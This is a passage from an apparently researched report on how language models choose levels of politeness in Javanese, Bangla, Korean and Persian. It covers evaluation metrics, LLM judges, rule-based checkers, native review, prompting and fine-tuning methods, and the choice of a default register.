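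### Instructions that leave out the relationship

A model trained on perfectly balanced text could still send the grandfather the wrong message. The Unggah-Ungguh collection gives one Indonesian sentence for all four versions of the request about the drinks, *Jika minuman akan disajikan, memberilah isyarat!* A model that starts from the Indonesian can't tell which of the four to write. English has the same problem, since "give a signal" could be addressed to a waiter or a king. Indonesian sometimes includes a word that hints at the right level, such as *kamu* ("you"), which suggests an equal or someone younger, or *Bapak* or *Ibu*, which suggests someone older or more senior. But many sentences have no such word, and even *Bapak* doesn't settle the choice between krama and krama alus.

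Missing information can also magnify an imbalance in the training text. Suppose 80 percent of the Javanese sentences in a model's training text are ngoko, and the prompt gives no information about the listener. If the model always picks the most likely wording, all of its output will be ngoko. Most products add some randomness, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it.

Chat products seldom know a user's age or standing, and the level the user writes in is misleading in the cases where a mistake is most offensive. Javanese elders often speak ngoko to younger people and expect krama in return, so an assistant that copied a grandfather's ngoko would be rude to him.

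Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten systems as interpreters between speakers of Arabic, Bangla, Indonesian and Korean. The 5,624 test cases came from film and television subtitles. For each one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no questions and later used it to grade the translations. Some questions were about meaning, some about purpose and tone, and some about social fit, including register and honorifics. Every system did best on meaning and worst on social fit. The table gives the average percentage of checks passed for each target language.

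| Translating into | Meaning | Purpose and tone | Social fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 69.9 | 56.8 | 51.4 |
| Bangla | 85.3 | 71.7 | 67.9 |
| Indonesian | 84.4 | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| Korean | 83.2 | 66.8 | 55.6 |

The social fit scores cover register along with other matters, such as saving face. The gap between the scores for meaning and social fit is about 28 points in Korean and 17 to 19 in the other three languages. Korean marks respect in its grammar more heavily than the others do, so register probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

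Haznitrama and Oh also tested seven of the systems with different instructions on about 1,090 difficult cases. When translating into Korean with a bare instruction, the systems passed 32 percent of the checks. Adding a description of the speakers and situation raised this to 36 percent. A fuller brief that also asked for a suitable register and tone raised it to 49 percent, and a brief with notes on the two languages and cultures raised it to 52 percent.

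It would be easy to conclude that knowing the relationship hardly helps. But the two shorter instructions asked for a literal translation and told the model not to adapt tone or register, so the model had been told to ignore much of what the description was for. The comparison shows that a description isn't enough if the other instructions work against it. How much it would help a model that was free to use it is still unknown. (The fuller briefs were also longer, and the study didn't test whether length alone made a difference.)

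Three of the ten systems, including Google Translate, were dedicated translation programs and received only the sentence and the names of the two languages. If the wedding hall used a program like that, its staff would have nowhere to enter what they knew about the grandfather.

### How an insulting message can get a good score

One common way to test a translation is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. The grandfather's message would pass this test because the ngoko and krama alus versions have the same Indonesian translation. A tester who reads only the Indonesian sees a correct sentence about drinks. Other tests convert both sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are. These tests have a similar weakness, since the two versions mean the same thing.

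BLEU and other scores that count matching words would catch this error, because the two versions share only the word *yen* ("if"). But these scores depend on how many words differ, and a single wrong word can be enough to make a sentence insulting. The Srini sentence, which had one wrong suffix, still scored 54 out of 100.

Test scores also depend on the politeness level of the reference answer. Aji and Cohn compared their professional krama translations with the ngoko translations of the same sentences and got a BLEU score of 8. A model that wrote flawless krama would therefore score badly on a test with ngoko reference answers. A developer who trusted that score could train the model to stop using polite forms.

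Automatic scoring can also miss excess formality. In one case from Haznitrama and Oh, an Indonesian speaker tells someone named Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate produced a Korean sentence with the formal ending *-seumnida*. CometKiwi, a program that estimates translation quality without a reference translation, gave it 0.895, a score in its top quarter. The same translation passed 2 of the checklist's 23 checks, mainly because it was too cold for a moment that needed warmth.

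Such cases are fairly common even for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system in the study. Haznitrama and Oh scored its translations with four standard quality measures. Depending on the measure, 10 to 12 percent of the translations in the top quarter passed no more than 60 percent of their checks. Many good translations also scored low, since 62 to 70 percent of those in the bottom quarter passed at least 90 percent of their checks.

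The real failure rate may be lower, because the grader was an estimated 12 to 19 points stricter than native speakers in Bangla, Indonesian and Korean. But a deployer still can't use a high score for quality to decide which messages are safe to send without review.

### How many errors LLM judges miss

Many teams now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Unlike a word-matching score, a judge can be asked directly whether a message is respectful enough. For *JuICE* (2026), researchers from KAIST, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada tested how well such judges find cultural and linguistic errors. They collected 1,050 answers to everyday requests, such as writing a story or giving advice, set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two language models marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers kept the 7,470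 errors that all the people who checked them agreed on. They put wrong register in the same category as problems with tone and unnatural phrasing.

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 percent of the errors, and only 46 percent of the passages it flagged contained an error. No judge caught more than 48 percent of the errors that people had found. Judges did best on grammar and facts that can be looked up, and worse on subtler cultural problems, such as a detail with the wrong associations or a missing custom.

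A judge can have high accuracy and still miss most errors. When judging one sentence at a time, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85 percent of the time but found only 24 percent of the faulty sentences. Its results imply that about 18 percent of the sentences were faulty, so a judge that approved every sentence would have been right about 82 percent of the time.

*JuICE* includes Bangla and Indonesian but not Javanese, and its judges had to look for every kind of error at once. A judge that knows the relationship and looks only for the wrong level of respect might well do better. Better prompts helped only modestly. With definitions and examples of each category, Gemma 4 found 39 percent of the errors, up from 34, but more of its alarms were false. When the examples covered only the more obvious errors, it got worse at finding four of the five subtler kinds. Any examples in a judge's prompt should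 therefore include wrong levels of respect as well as bad grammar.

Haznitrama and Oh tested judge models by reversing checklist questions so that the right answer changed from yes to no. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 97 to 39 percent, which suggests that its answers tended to follow whatever the question implied. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6 points. A team working in Javanese could easily run a similar test by asking a judge whether a message is respectful enough for a grandfather and, separately, whether it is too casual for him. The team could then reject any judge that often answers yes to both.

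### A rule based on Korean verb endings

Some of the judges in *LoCar*, the test of Korean in-car assistants, seem to have approved almost every reply. They checked whether each reply kept to a required speech level: casual *hae*, friendly but polite *haeyo*, or formal *hapsyo*. Human reviewers found that 21 of the 54 replies in the *hapsyo* set met the requirement, so a judge that approved all 54 would have agreed with them 39 percent of the time. Three of the eight judges had exactly that score.

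The researchers improved the results by first checking the verb endings that mark the speech level. "Go", for instance, is *gamnida* in hapsyo, *gayo* in haeyo and *ga* in hae. The check splits a reply into sentences and looks at how each one ends, normally with a verb. If any ending belongs to the wrong level, the reply fails, and only the remaining replies go to the judge. The table shows the average agreement with human reviewers across the eight judges.

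| Required level | Judge alone | Verb endings, then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hae | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Haeyo | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Hapsyo | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.94 |

For hapsyo, the rule seems to account for nearly all of the agreement. Adding it raised agreement from 39 to 100 percent for three judges, and a judge that approves everything adds nothing to a rule. With DeepSeek V3.1, agreement reached only 87 percent, presumably because the judge rejected correct replies that had passed the rule. The researchers report no score for the rule alone, although it would require the least computation and is perhaps the best option for hapsyo.

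These results may be somewhat too favorable, because the researchers added the rule after seeing the judges fail on the same replies. The published list of endings also has a gap. It accepts *-da* for both hae and hapsyo, so the blunt *ganda* ("go") would pass in a reply that should be formal. The judge would then have to catch the error, and some of these judges apparently caught very few.

### Whether word lists could do the same for Javanese

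*LoCar* warns that its rule won't work in languages that mark politeness differently. In Javanese, a word anywhere in the sentence can be at the wrong level, so a program has to check more than the sentence ending. It could start by flagging the ngoko affixes *-e*, *-ake* and *di-* in any message meant for an elder. The message to the grandfather has all three, in *wedange* and *diladekake*.

The program would also need a dictionary, because searching for letters alone gives false matches. A search for *di-* would find the krama prefix *dipun-* and *dinten*, the krama word for "day". A search for *-e* would find *sare*, the krama inggil word for "sleep".

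A word list could then flag ngoko words that have a politer equivalent, such as *arep* ("going to"), which should be *badhe*. Together, the two checks would have caught everything GPT-4o left too plain in the remark about nice-smelling hair: *rambut*, *nganggo* and the ending on *ambune*.

The checker should report each of these words separately. The word-list program that Farhansyah and colleagues used to identify levels gives each sentence only one label, so it could label a long polite sentence as krama despite a single *kowe*.

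Word lists are least reliable for identifying who is being honoured. Speakers shouldn't use the verb *paringi* for their own giving, but a rule that flags it in any sentence containing a word for "I" would reject a correct krama alus sentence from the collection, *Mobilipun adalem unduraken, panjenengan paringi dhawuh!* ("I'm reversing my car, give me a signal!"). Here the speaker, *adalem* ("I"), is reversing, and the listener, *panjenengan* ("you"), is giving the signal. Checking the nearest pronoun would work better, but Javanese speakers often leave pronouns out.

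An LLM judge could help with this part, because working out who gives what to whom depends on meaning, and current models interpret meaning fairly well even in krama. The word list would find *paringi*, and the judge would only have to identify who is giving. There appears to be no published test of this combination in Javanese. A fair test would compare the list alone, the judge alone and the two together on the same human-labelled replies. The replies should include real messages with typing errors and Indonesian words, since simple programs get their high scores on clean dictionary sentences.

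Any such checker also needs to know which level is required. *LoCar* assigned a level to every reply in advance. A word list can show that a message is in ngoko, but not whether its reader is someone, such as a grandfather, who should be addressed more respectfully.

### Why half the alarms can be false

Even a very accurate checker will raise many false alarms if most replies are right. Suppose a model uses the wrong level in 5 percent of 1,000 replies, and a checker correctly judges 95 percent of the wrong replies and 95 percent of the right ones. The table shows the average result.

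| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong level | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Right level | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

Half of the 95 alarms are false. The checker is wrong about only 5 percent of the good replies, but there are 19 times as many good replies as bad ones. If *e* is the share of replies that are wrong and *a* is the checker's accuracy on both kinds, then

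share of alarms that are real = *ea* ÷ (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*))

As a model improves, a larger share of the same checker's alarms are false. About 83 percent of the alarms are real if a fifth of the replies are wrong, but only 16 percent are real if one reply in a hundred is wrong.

A program therefore should not rewrite every flagged reply, because in this example it would rewrite as many good replies as bad ones. Having people review the flagged replies is safer. At the $0.30 a sentence that Aji and Cohn paid for reviewing, checking the 95 flagged replies would cost about $29, compared with $300 for all 1,000.

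Someone should also read a random sample of the replies that weren't flagged, because the checker may be worse than the team thinks. If it caught only 48 percent of the wrong replies, as the best judge did with human-found errors in *JuICE*, it would miss 26 of the 50. A sample of 30 unflagged replies would have about a 40 percent chance of including none of those 26, and a sample of 100 would have about a 5 percent chance.

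Planting errors is a quicker way to test a checker. Haznitrama and Oh altered one requirement in translations and found that three judges noticed 81 to 90 percent of the changes. All three were worse at noticing changes to social fit than changes to meaning. For Javanese, a team could take krama alus sentences from the Unggah-Ungguh collection, replace one word in each with its ngoko equivalent, and count how many replacements the checker finds.

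### What native reviewers need to do

Native speakers have to decide which level of politeness to use for each reader, label the replies used to test the checker, and judge whether the replies it flags are errors. They need to know who is talking to whom. For example, a reviewer who sees *Yen wedange arep diladekake, ngabanana!* without this context will find nothing wrong with it.

The native speakers who reviewed translations for Haznitrama and Oh didn't see the original lines, and they marked 8 to 17 percent of their answers as unsure. In three of the four languages, the unsure answers agreed with the judge noticeably less often than the rest. A review form should therefore give the ages and roles of both people in the conversation, include the previous message and allow "unsure" as an answer. It should also hide the judge's verdict until the reviewer has answered, as Haznitrama and Oh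 did, so that reviewers aren't tempted to agree with it.

Two people should review each reply independently. In *JuICE*, the second native speaker confirmed 87 percent of the errors that the first had marked in Bangla answers, but only 72 percent in Indonesian ones. Formal language may be especially hard to agree on. The Korean reviewers in *LoCar* agreed almost perfectly about casual hae (0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but less about formal hapsyo (0.65). If two competent reviewers still disagree after discussing a reply, the test should accept both levels.

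The choice of reviewers matters too. *JuICE* recruited largely through universities. All ten of its Indonesian reviewers were under 45, six of them under 25, and 13 of the 14 in Bangladesh were men. A company that recruits the same way will have few reviewers of the grandfather's age, though people that age are the most likely to be those who should be addressed in krama.

Age doesn't guarantee a good command of krama, as Miyake's exercise with the money sentence showed. A short entrance test would help. Candidates could rewrite perhaps twenty sentences at a stated level, including at least one in which the speaker gives something to a superior.

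Reviewers should also rate the severity of each error as high, medium or low, as those in *JuICE* did. An assistant calling the grandfather *kowe* is reason enough to delay a release. Using *nganggo* instead of *ngagem* in an otherwise respectful message may not be, but reviewers of his generation should decide.

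## Correcting the model with instructions, word lists and further training

Once reviewers know that the wedding hall's assistant writes to grandfathers in ngoko, the easiest remedy is to change its instructions. Adding a word list takes a little more work, and further training takes the most. Published trials on Javanese speech levels are few and weak, so much of the evidence for these remedies comes from studies of Bangla letters, Korean dialogues and Persian etiquette.

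### Instructions that settle the level in advance

In *Polite on the Surface, Broken in Practice*, the BLADE researchers had five large models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, write Bangla documents such as a pupil's application to a headmaster for leave. They compared a plain prompt with a template that listed the parts of the letter in order, gave the addressee, the applicant and the reason for the request, and included an instruction to keep honorifics consistent. Three experts in Bangla philology rated samples out of 5.

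| Rating | Plain prompt | Prompt with the format |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1.85 | 4.20 |
| Fluency | 2.40 | 3.80 |
| Cultural fit | 2.15 | 3.50 |

"Cultural fit" meant using honorifics consistently, mainly by not switching between *apni* and *tumi*. The improvement is large, but it's unclear exactly what caused it, because the paper describes the plain condition as using the same template.

The hints about etiquette that Farhansyah and colleagues added to their Javanese prompts had no such effect. A likely reason is that a leave application has only one suitable pronoun. The reader is a headmaster, so the answer is *apni*, and the model only has to stick to it. In the Javanese dialogues, the model had to work out from two roles who outranked whom, choose a level and then find the words for it. A hint that krama alus is for people of much higher standing leaves all of that work to the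 model. (The Bangla tests also used newer models, so the comparison isn't a clean one.)

A deployer can make the Javanese task more like the Bangla letter with explicit instructions. Staff at the wedding hall could record that the client is the bride's grandfather, and ordinary software could turn that into an instruction to write in krama alus, using krama inggil words for his actions but never for the assistant's own. An example sentence would help because the names of the levels are ambiguous. In the tests by Prayoga and colleagues, Gemini produced good krama alus from prompts that named the level.

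More examples may help further. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on taarof, the Iranian custom of ritual politeness. When a taxi driver tells a passenger to ride as his guest, for instance, the passenger should insist on paying. Llama 3 8B responded suitably in 37 percent of the test situations that called for taarof. With twelve worked examples in the prompt, one for each kind of situation, the share rose to 58 percent.

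Translating the scenarios from English into Persian helped too. On situations that called for taarof, DeepSeek V3 improved from 37 to 69 percent and GPT-4o gained 33 points. A Javanese team could try the same simple change, but it would have to choose a speech level for its instructions. Instructions in ngoko might well lead the model to answer in ngoko, so the team should write them in krama and compare the results with those from Indonesian instructions.

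### Word lists in the prompt

Naming the level of respect won't help a model that doesn't know the words for it, but a prompt can supply them. For some of their tests, Aji and Cohn looked up each word of a question in a dictionary and listed the translations in the prompt. However, they published only the best score from several kinds of prompt, so we can't tell whether the dictionary helped.

*Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes a small model trained to translate unfamiliar languages using dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar notes in the prompt. Its score in training reached 0.68 with all three, 0.62 without the dictionary and only 0.29 with no help. The researchers rank the dictionary as the most useful, but these figures suggest that a model can do quite well with only examples and grammar notes. A list of krama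 words should therefore come with krama sentences that use them.

Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, combined a dictionary with examples to produce new text, which developers could later use for training. Their method has four stages:

1. The team collects a dictionary and estimates how common each word is. Most of these languages lack reliable counts, so the team uses the frequency of each word's English translation in Google Books.
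2. A native speaker writes 40 sentences and 5 paragraphs, and records which dictionary words each one uses.
3. For every new text, a program draws 300 words from the dictionary. Thirty come from roughly the 500 most common words, and the other 270 are rarer words related to a random topic, such as food or family.
4. A language model receives the 300 words and three of the native speaker's texts. It writes a new text with whichever words fit, and ignores the rest.

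They tried this in six languages with three small commercial models, and two native speakers of each language rated the fluency of the results from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for 15-word sentences in four of the languages.

| Language | Topic only | With examples | With examples and word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Minangkabau | 3.56 | 3.79 | 4.02 |
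| Acehnese | 2.85 | 3.24 | 3.89 |
| Hitu | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.87 |

The method helped most with the languages the models were worst at. They could barely write Hitu without its dictionary, which has only 1,347 words. In Javanese, the word list made the text less fluent. Sinanta and colleagues blame a dialect mismatch, because the dictionary mainly covers Yogyakarta Javanese and their annotator speaks Arekan, an eastern dialect.

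The Javanese text did become more varied. Its diversity score for 15-word sentences rose from 0.31 with examples alone to 0.61 with the word list. The share of words missing from the dictionary also fell, from 20 to 9 percent, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the prompt had supplied words from the same dictionary.

As published, the method can't distinguish speech levels. Its dictionary entries have no field for a word's level, and its frequency estimates don't account for it. *Mangan*, *nedha* and *dhahar* all mean "eat". If the dictionary translates them that way, the program treats them as equally common and may offer all three for the same sentence. Mixed levels could have contributed to the low Javanese ratings, although the published feedback is only about dialect.

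A version for krama seems feasible. The team would label every word with its level, then draw only krama words and those ngoko words that have no politer form. The native speaker would have to write all the examples in krama, because a list of separate words doesn't show endings such as *-ipun*. Krama alus would be harder, because the team would also have to specify in the prompt whom words like *dhahar* should honour. The team could then use the labelled list to check the output for words at the wrong level, much as *LoCar* used a list of verb endings for Korean.

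Sinanta and colleagues haven't yet trained a model on their generated text, so its value for training is unknown. For a live product, a much shorter list may be enough. The assistant could draft its message to the grandfather, and a program could look up the ngoko words in the draft and return *badhe* for *arep*, *unjukanipun* for *wedange* and *dipunladosaken* for *diladekake*. The model would then rewrite the message with those words. There appears to be no published test of this, but a team could run one in an afternoon with a few dozen sentences from the Unggah-Ungguh collection.

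### Switching to a regional model

A deployer could also switch to a model built for the region, such as SahabatAI, but Aji and Cohn found no clear advantage for regional models across their Indonesian tests. SahabatAI did slightly better than the other models, mostly in language inference and causal reasoning. SEA-LION, a Southeast Asian model also derived from Google's Gemma, showed no such improvement and did worse at answering questions.

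The results for speech levels are mixed too. The Gemma-based SahabatAI was much better than Gemma 2 at identifying a sentence's level, but neither version of SahabatAI chose levels well in the dialogues.

Similarly, Dorna, a version of Llama 3 further trained on Persian text, correctly handled 41 percent of the situations calling for taarof, slightly fewer than the original Llama 3. More text in a language teaches a model more vocabulary, but it teaches polite behaviour only if the text contains examples of it. Extra Javanese text from the web would probably be mostly ngoko, so it could strengthen a model's tendency to use ngoko where a more respectful level is needed.

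Regional models may be more useful as a starting point for further training. For example, *Culturally-Nuanced Story Generation for Reasoning in Low-Resource Languages* (2025) trained SahabatAI to write endings for short Javanese and Sundanese stories. Raters slightly preferred the version trained on stories by another language model to the version trained on machine translations. The paper did not measure the register of the endings.

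### Fine-tuning on Bangla letters and dialogues

BLADE is the most direct attempt so far to improve honorifics by fine-tuning. It has 4,196 prompts with example answers on 2,008 topics. About three fifths of the topics are for applications and the rest for dialogues. The researchers took 1,972 examples from school textbooks and 1,382 from websites, and wrote the other 842 themselves. A program flagged any *tumi* or *tui* in an entry labelled formal, and a person corrected or removed the entry if it was wrong.

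They trained four small models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes fine-tuning much cheaper. A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a grid *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and learns a correction made from two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*:

new grid = *W* + *s* × *BA*

Here *s* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In BLADE's setup, *B* would then be 4,096 by 16 and *A* would be 16 by 4,096. Together they would contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. The researchers also stored the unchanged numbers rounded to 4 bits each, so two modest graphics cards were enough for the training.

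Engineers call this combination of rounding and LoRA "QLoRA". According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, QLoRA has not been shown to match full fine-tuning for models with 33 or 65 billion parameters. BLADE's models are smaller, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

The table gives scores before and after training. The human ratings are out of 5, and the LLM judge, GPT-4.1, scored the answers out of 10.

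| Model | BLEU | Human rating | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 8B | 0.8 → 17.7 | 2.13 → 4.74 | 3.8 → 8.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.0 → 15.3 | 2.21 → 4.70 | 4.2 → 8.7 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.9 → 16.3 | 2.05 → 4.63 | 3.1 → 8.4 |
| TigerLLM 1B | 1.2 → 7.2 | 1.80 → 4.61 | 1.5 → 7.2 |

These gains are large, but they give little evidence of how well the models learned to show respect. Each human rating averages structure, fluency and honorifics, and the judge gave a single score for structure, honorifics and relevance. The researchers report that all three human ratings exceeded 4.6 after training, but they give no separate before-and-after figures for honorifics in the small models.

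The untrained models were also close to incoherent. Asked for a leave application, Llama 3.2 produced a jumble that included temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit and the word "China" several times. It also mixed *apni* with *tumi*, a smaller problem than the incoherence. Almost any training on real Bangla letters would have improved such a model, so the gains don't show that BLADE's attention to honorifics caused them. TigerLLM, built specifically for Bangla, had the lowest ratings both before and after training, though it was also the smallest of the four models.

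Some test letters may have closely resembled the training letters. BLADE has about two examples per topic, and the researchers divided them by broad category, not by topic, so one application for advance leave could have been in the training set and another in the test set.

The researchers conclude that well-chosen data matters more than model size. As part of their evidence, they report that the trained Qwen2 scored 0.748 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.728 with the plain prompt. But Gemini scored 0.751 when the prompt included the format. Although Qwen2 still led on BLEU, a team with access to a strong model should try the better prompt before paying for training.

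BLADE's treatment of pronouns is a bigger problem for a chat assistant. The researchers describe Bangla as having two levels of "you", *apni* and *tumi*, whereas Sijan and colleagues count three. BLADE's guidelines mention *tui* only as an error in formal text. They also check whether a document keeps to one level, but not whether that level suits the relationship. An aunt's birthday message that called her small niece *apni* throughout would pass this check, even though *apni* is too formal for the niece.

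BLADE could even make this error more common, because the researchers acknowledge that their collection leans towards formal Bangla, and models already tend to be too formal in the language. A simple check would be to give the models trained on BLADE the 590 pronoun questions from BanglaSocialBench and compare their errors with those of the same models before that training. Until someone does this, BLADE is stronger evidence that the training would help a tool that drafts official letters than one that talks to families.

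There is even less evidence for Javanese. In *From Corpus to Benchmark*, Yuliawati, Alfina and Budi (2025) fine-tuned three translation models on 1,000 pairs of Indonesian and krama sentences, and NLLB-200 did best. A model that always translates into krama could suit a business whose clients are all strangers, but it would still need help with the krama inggil words used to honour people.

### Learning from dialogues that break the rules

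Unlike BLADE, which gives a model only good examples, *NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) also includes bad ones. It contains 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean, generated with GPT-4.1. In a third of them the speakers follow a social norm, in another third someone breaks one, and in the rest someone breaks a norm and then repairs the damage, for example by apologising.

GPT-4.1 first wrote a short description of each situation, covering the speakers' relationship and tone. Its Korean descriptions often had the wrong honorifics or an unsuitable tone, so the researchers corrected a small number by hand. For each new description, a program found similar corrected ones, which GPT-4.1 used as a guide to revise its own. It repeated this until it judged the result good enough, which took 1.2 rounds on average. Ratings of the Korean language quality rose from 3.59 to 4.91 out of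 5. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogue only after these revisions, so an error in the description was less likely to spread through a whole conversation.

Hong and colleagues next fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on dialogues that follow the norms. Korean speakers preferred the fine-tuned model's replies to the original model's in 68 percent of comparisons. In Chinese, raters chose the fine-tuned model 77 percent of the time, a model trained on an older dataset called NormDial 18 percent of the time, and the original model 5 percent of the time.

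In a separate test with conversations that began with someone breaking a norm, raters preferred a model trained on all three kinds of dialogue to one trained on NormDial in 82 percent of cases. Hong and colleagues credit the repair dialogues, but the two collections differ in many other ways. Training the same model with and without the repair dialogues would be a fairer test.

The raters judged overall quality, so these figures don't show how much the honorifics improved. There were also only six raters, all graduate students. The revision method still looks worth copying in Javanese, because experts need to correct only a small set of examples. Repair dialogues could also be useful. An assistant that has just addressed a grandfather in ngoko needs to apologise in krama and keep using it, which it wouldn't learn from ordinary letters.

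### Training on right and wrong levels in pairs

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer in each pair more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular version, DPO, as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The older method first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, while DPO learns directly from the pairs.

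Suppose the prompt describes the grandfather and asks for the message about the drinks. The right answer is in krama alus and the wrong one is in ngoko. Let *r*₁ be the probability of the right answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model, and let *r*₂ be the same ratio for the wrong answer. Training tries to reduce

loss = −ln σ(β × (ln *r*₁ − ln *r*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−*z*)

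At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. The setting β controls how strongly training holds the model close to its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the krama alus answer and halves that of the ngoko answer.

The Unggah-Ungguh collection already has the same sentences at several levels, so it could supply many such pairs, at least for research. Someone would have to add the relationship between writer and reader, and include pairs in which the casual answer is right. For a message to the grandfather's ten-year-old grandson, the preferred answer should be in ngoko and the rejected one in krama alus. Without such cases, the model may learn that krama is always better. In Bangla, *apni* should be the wrong answer in more of the pairs, but the readers should include enough senior officials that the model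 doesn't stop using it altogether.

Some pairs should differ by only one word. For example, when the speaker gives something to an elder, the right answer could use *nyaosi* and the wrong one *maringi*. Without such pairs, the model could do well in training by telling ngoko from krama and not learn whom a krama inggil verb honours.

No published trial of this on speech levels has turned up. The closest work is a study of taarof by Gohari Sadr and colleagues. They trained Llama 3 8B on 532 examples, including suitable and unsuitable responses to the same situations, and tested it on 105 other situations. Their reported percentages imply that 78 of these called for taarof and 27 for a direct answer. The table gives the percentage of suitable responses.

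| Method | Taarof expected | Directness expected |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 37.2 | 63.0 |
| Twelve examples in the prompt | 57.6 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.0 | 77.8 |
| DPO | 79.5 | 70.4 |
| Native speakers (on a different selection) | 81.8 | 90.9 |

DPO brought the model close to native speakers where taarof was expected, and it didn't make the model overuse taarof elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning beat DPO on direct answers by only two of 27 situations. Where taarof was expected, fine-tuning did barely better than putting twelve examples in the prompt, which needs no training and so is worth trying first.

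GPT-4 wrote some of the training responses and also graded the results, which may have favoured the trained model. Its grades agreed with human judgements in 94 percent of a sample of 50. A more serious problem for applying the method to Javanese is that taarof is mainly about what to say, such as whether to accept an offer. Llama could already produce the English words needed to decline a cup of coffee politely. DPO makes some answers more likely than others, but it is a poor way to add words that a model can't already produce. A model that can't write *dipunladosaken* would first need ordinary fine-tuning on krama text.

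The choice of preference-training algorithm may not matter much. In *CARE* (2025), researchers trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of better and worse answers to cultural questions in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, and three such algorithms worked about equally well. A team would therefore do better to spend its time on the answer pairs.

A Javanese pilot on the scale of the taarof study would need about 530 pairs, or 1,060 sentences, which would cost roughly $1,170 at the prices Aji and Cohn paid for translation and review. The team should put all versions of a sentence in the same set, either training or test, and compare the trained model with the original model given twelve good examples in its prompt. It should also report results for elders and children separately, because a model that had only learned to write krama to everyone would improve with elders and get worse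 with children.

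## Choosing a default register and the uses to exclude

Even when a model writes every level well, someone has to decide which one it should use. The wedding hall's staff can record that a client is the bride's grandfather, but a public assistant starts with no such record. Its developer therefore has to choose a default register, the level of respect the assistant uses when the relationship is unknown. A default suits some uses better than others.

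### What the model needs to know for each use

| Use | What the model needs to know | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the user | The user's rough age and preferred level | Once, near the start |
| Drafting for the user to send | Who the reader is, how the sender normally speaks to that person, and whom else the text mentions | Every time, unless the user has already said |
| Describing other people | Each person's standing and, in Javanese, who will read the text | Once for each organisation or document |

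A wrong level of respect is easiest to correct when the model is addressing the user, because the user sees the reply and can ask for a different level. A product can therefore start with a default and adjust it.

The assistant shouldn't have a default register when it drafts messages for users. A teenager who chats with it in ngoko may want a message to her headmaster, and the assistant can't tell that from her own style. It would often be enough to ask, "Would you speak ngoko or krama to this person face to face?" Many people who can't write good krama probably still know who expects it from them. If the user doesn't know, the assistant can offer a draft in Indonesian.

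The right level doesn't guarantee a polite message. In *Indirect Speech Acts in Javanese* (2024), Atmawati, Kurniawati and colleagues analysed conversations they had secretly recorded around Magelang, in Central Java. In one, a travelling vendor sells vegetables to a woman who owes him money. He speaks politely and she answers in ngoko. Without mentioning the debt, he says that Eid is coming and that he hopes for a good income and some savings. She promises to pay the next day. If a model wrote "please pay what you owe" in flawless krama, the message would be much blunter than the vendor's. A drafting tool should therefore ask what the message is for, and offer an indirect version of any request, refusal or complaint.

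An organisation can usually decide in advance how respectfully a model should describe other people. One sentence in the Unggah-Ungguh collection is about a customer, Bu Haiti, who is going to buy 25 kilos of sugar. "Going to buy" is *arep tuku* in ngoko and *arep mundhut* in ngoko alus. Two shop assistants chatting in ngoko could use either, but only *mundhut* honours the customer. The shop could instruct the model to use honouring verbs for every customer.

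Bangla needs a similar rule, because "he" or "she" is *tini* in respectful text and *se* in plain text. A hospital could require *tini* for all its staff. The respectful word for "his" or "her", *tãr*, differs from the plain *tar* only by a mark for a nasal vowel, and Mukherjee and colleagues warned their annotators that writers use the two interchangeably. A checker should therefore look at the verb as well.

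### Ngoko, krama, Indonesian or a setting

Miyake describes a dilemma for Javanese people who didn't grow up with court etiquette. They might offend someone by speaking ngoko or make mistakes in krama, so many of them use Indonesian, which sounds polite, modern and educated. The developer of an assistant has the same three options and can also let users choose.

| Default | Main advantage | Main risk |
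|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | It is the everyday level, and most models write it best | It can insult elders and strangers |
| Krama | It suits strangers, customers and older people | Models make more mistakes in it, and some users won't understand it |
| Indonesian | It avoids the choice of speech level | Users who wanted Javanese don't get it |
| The user's choice | It can fit each person | Some users will never open the settings |

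A ngoko default is hard to defend for a product that anyone can use, though it would suit a game for children. Krama is a better choice for a business. A krama default can sound as relaxed as the vegetable vendor, who used polite forms with his customer but said *napa* for "what", a shorter everyday form of *menapa*.

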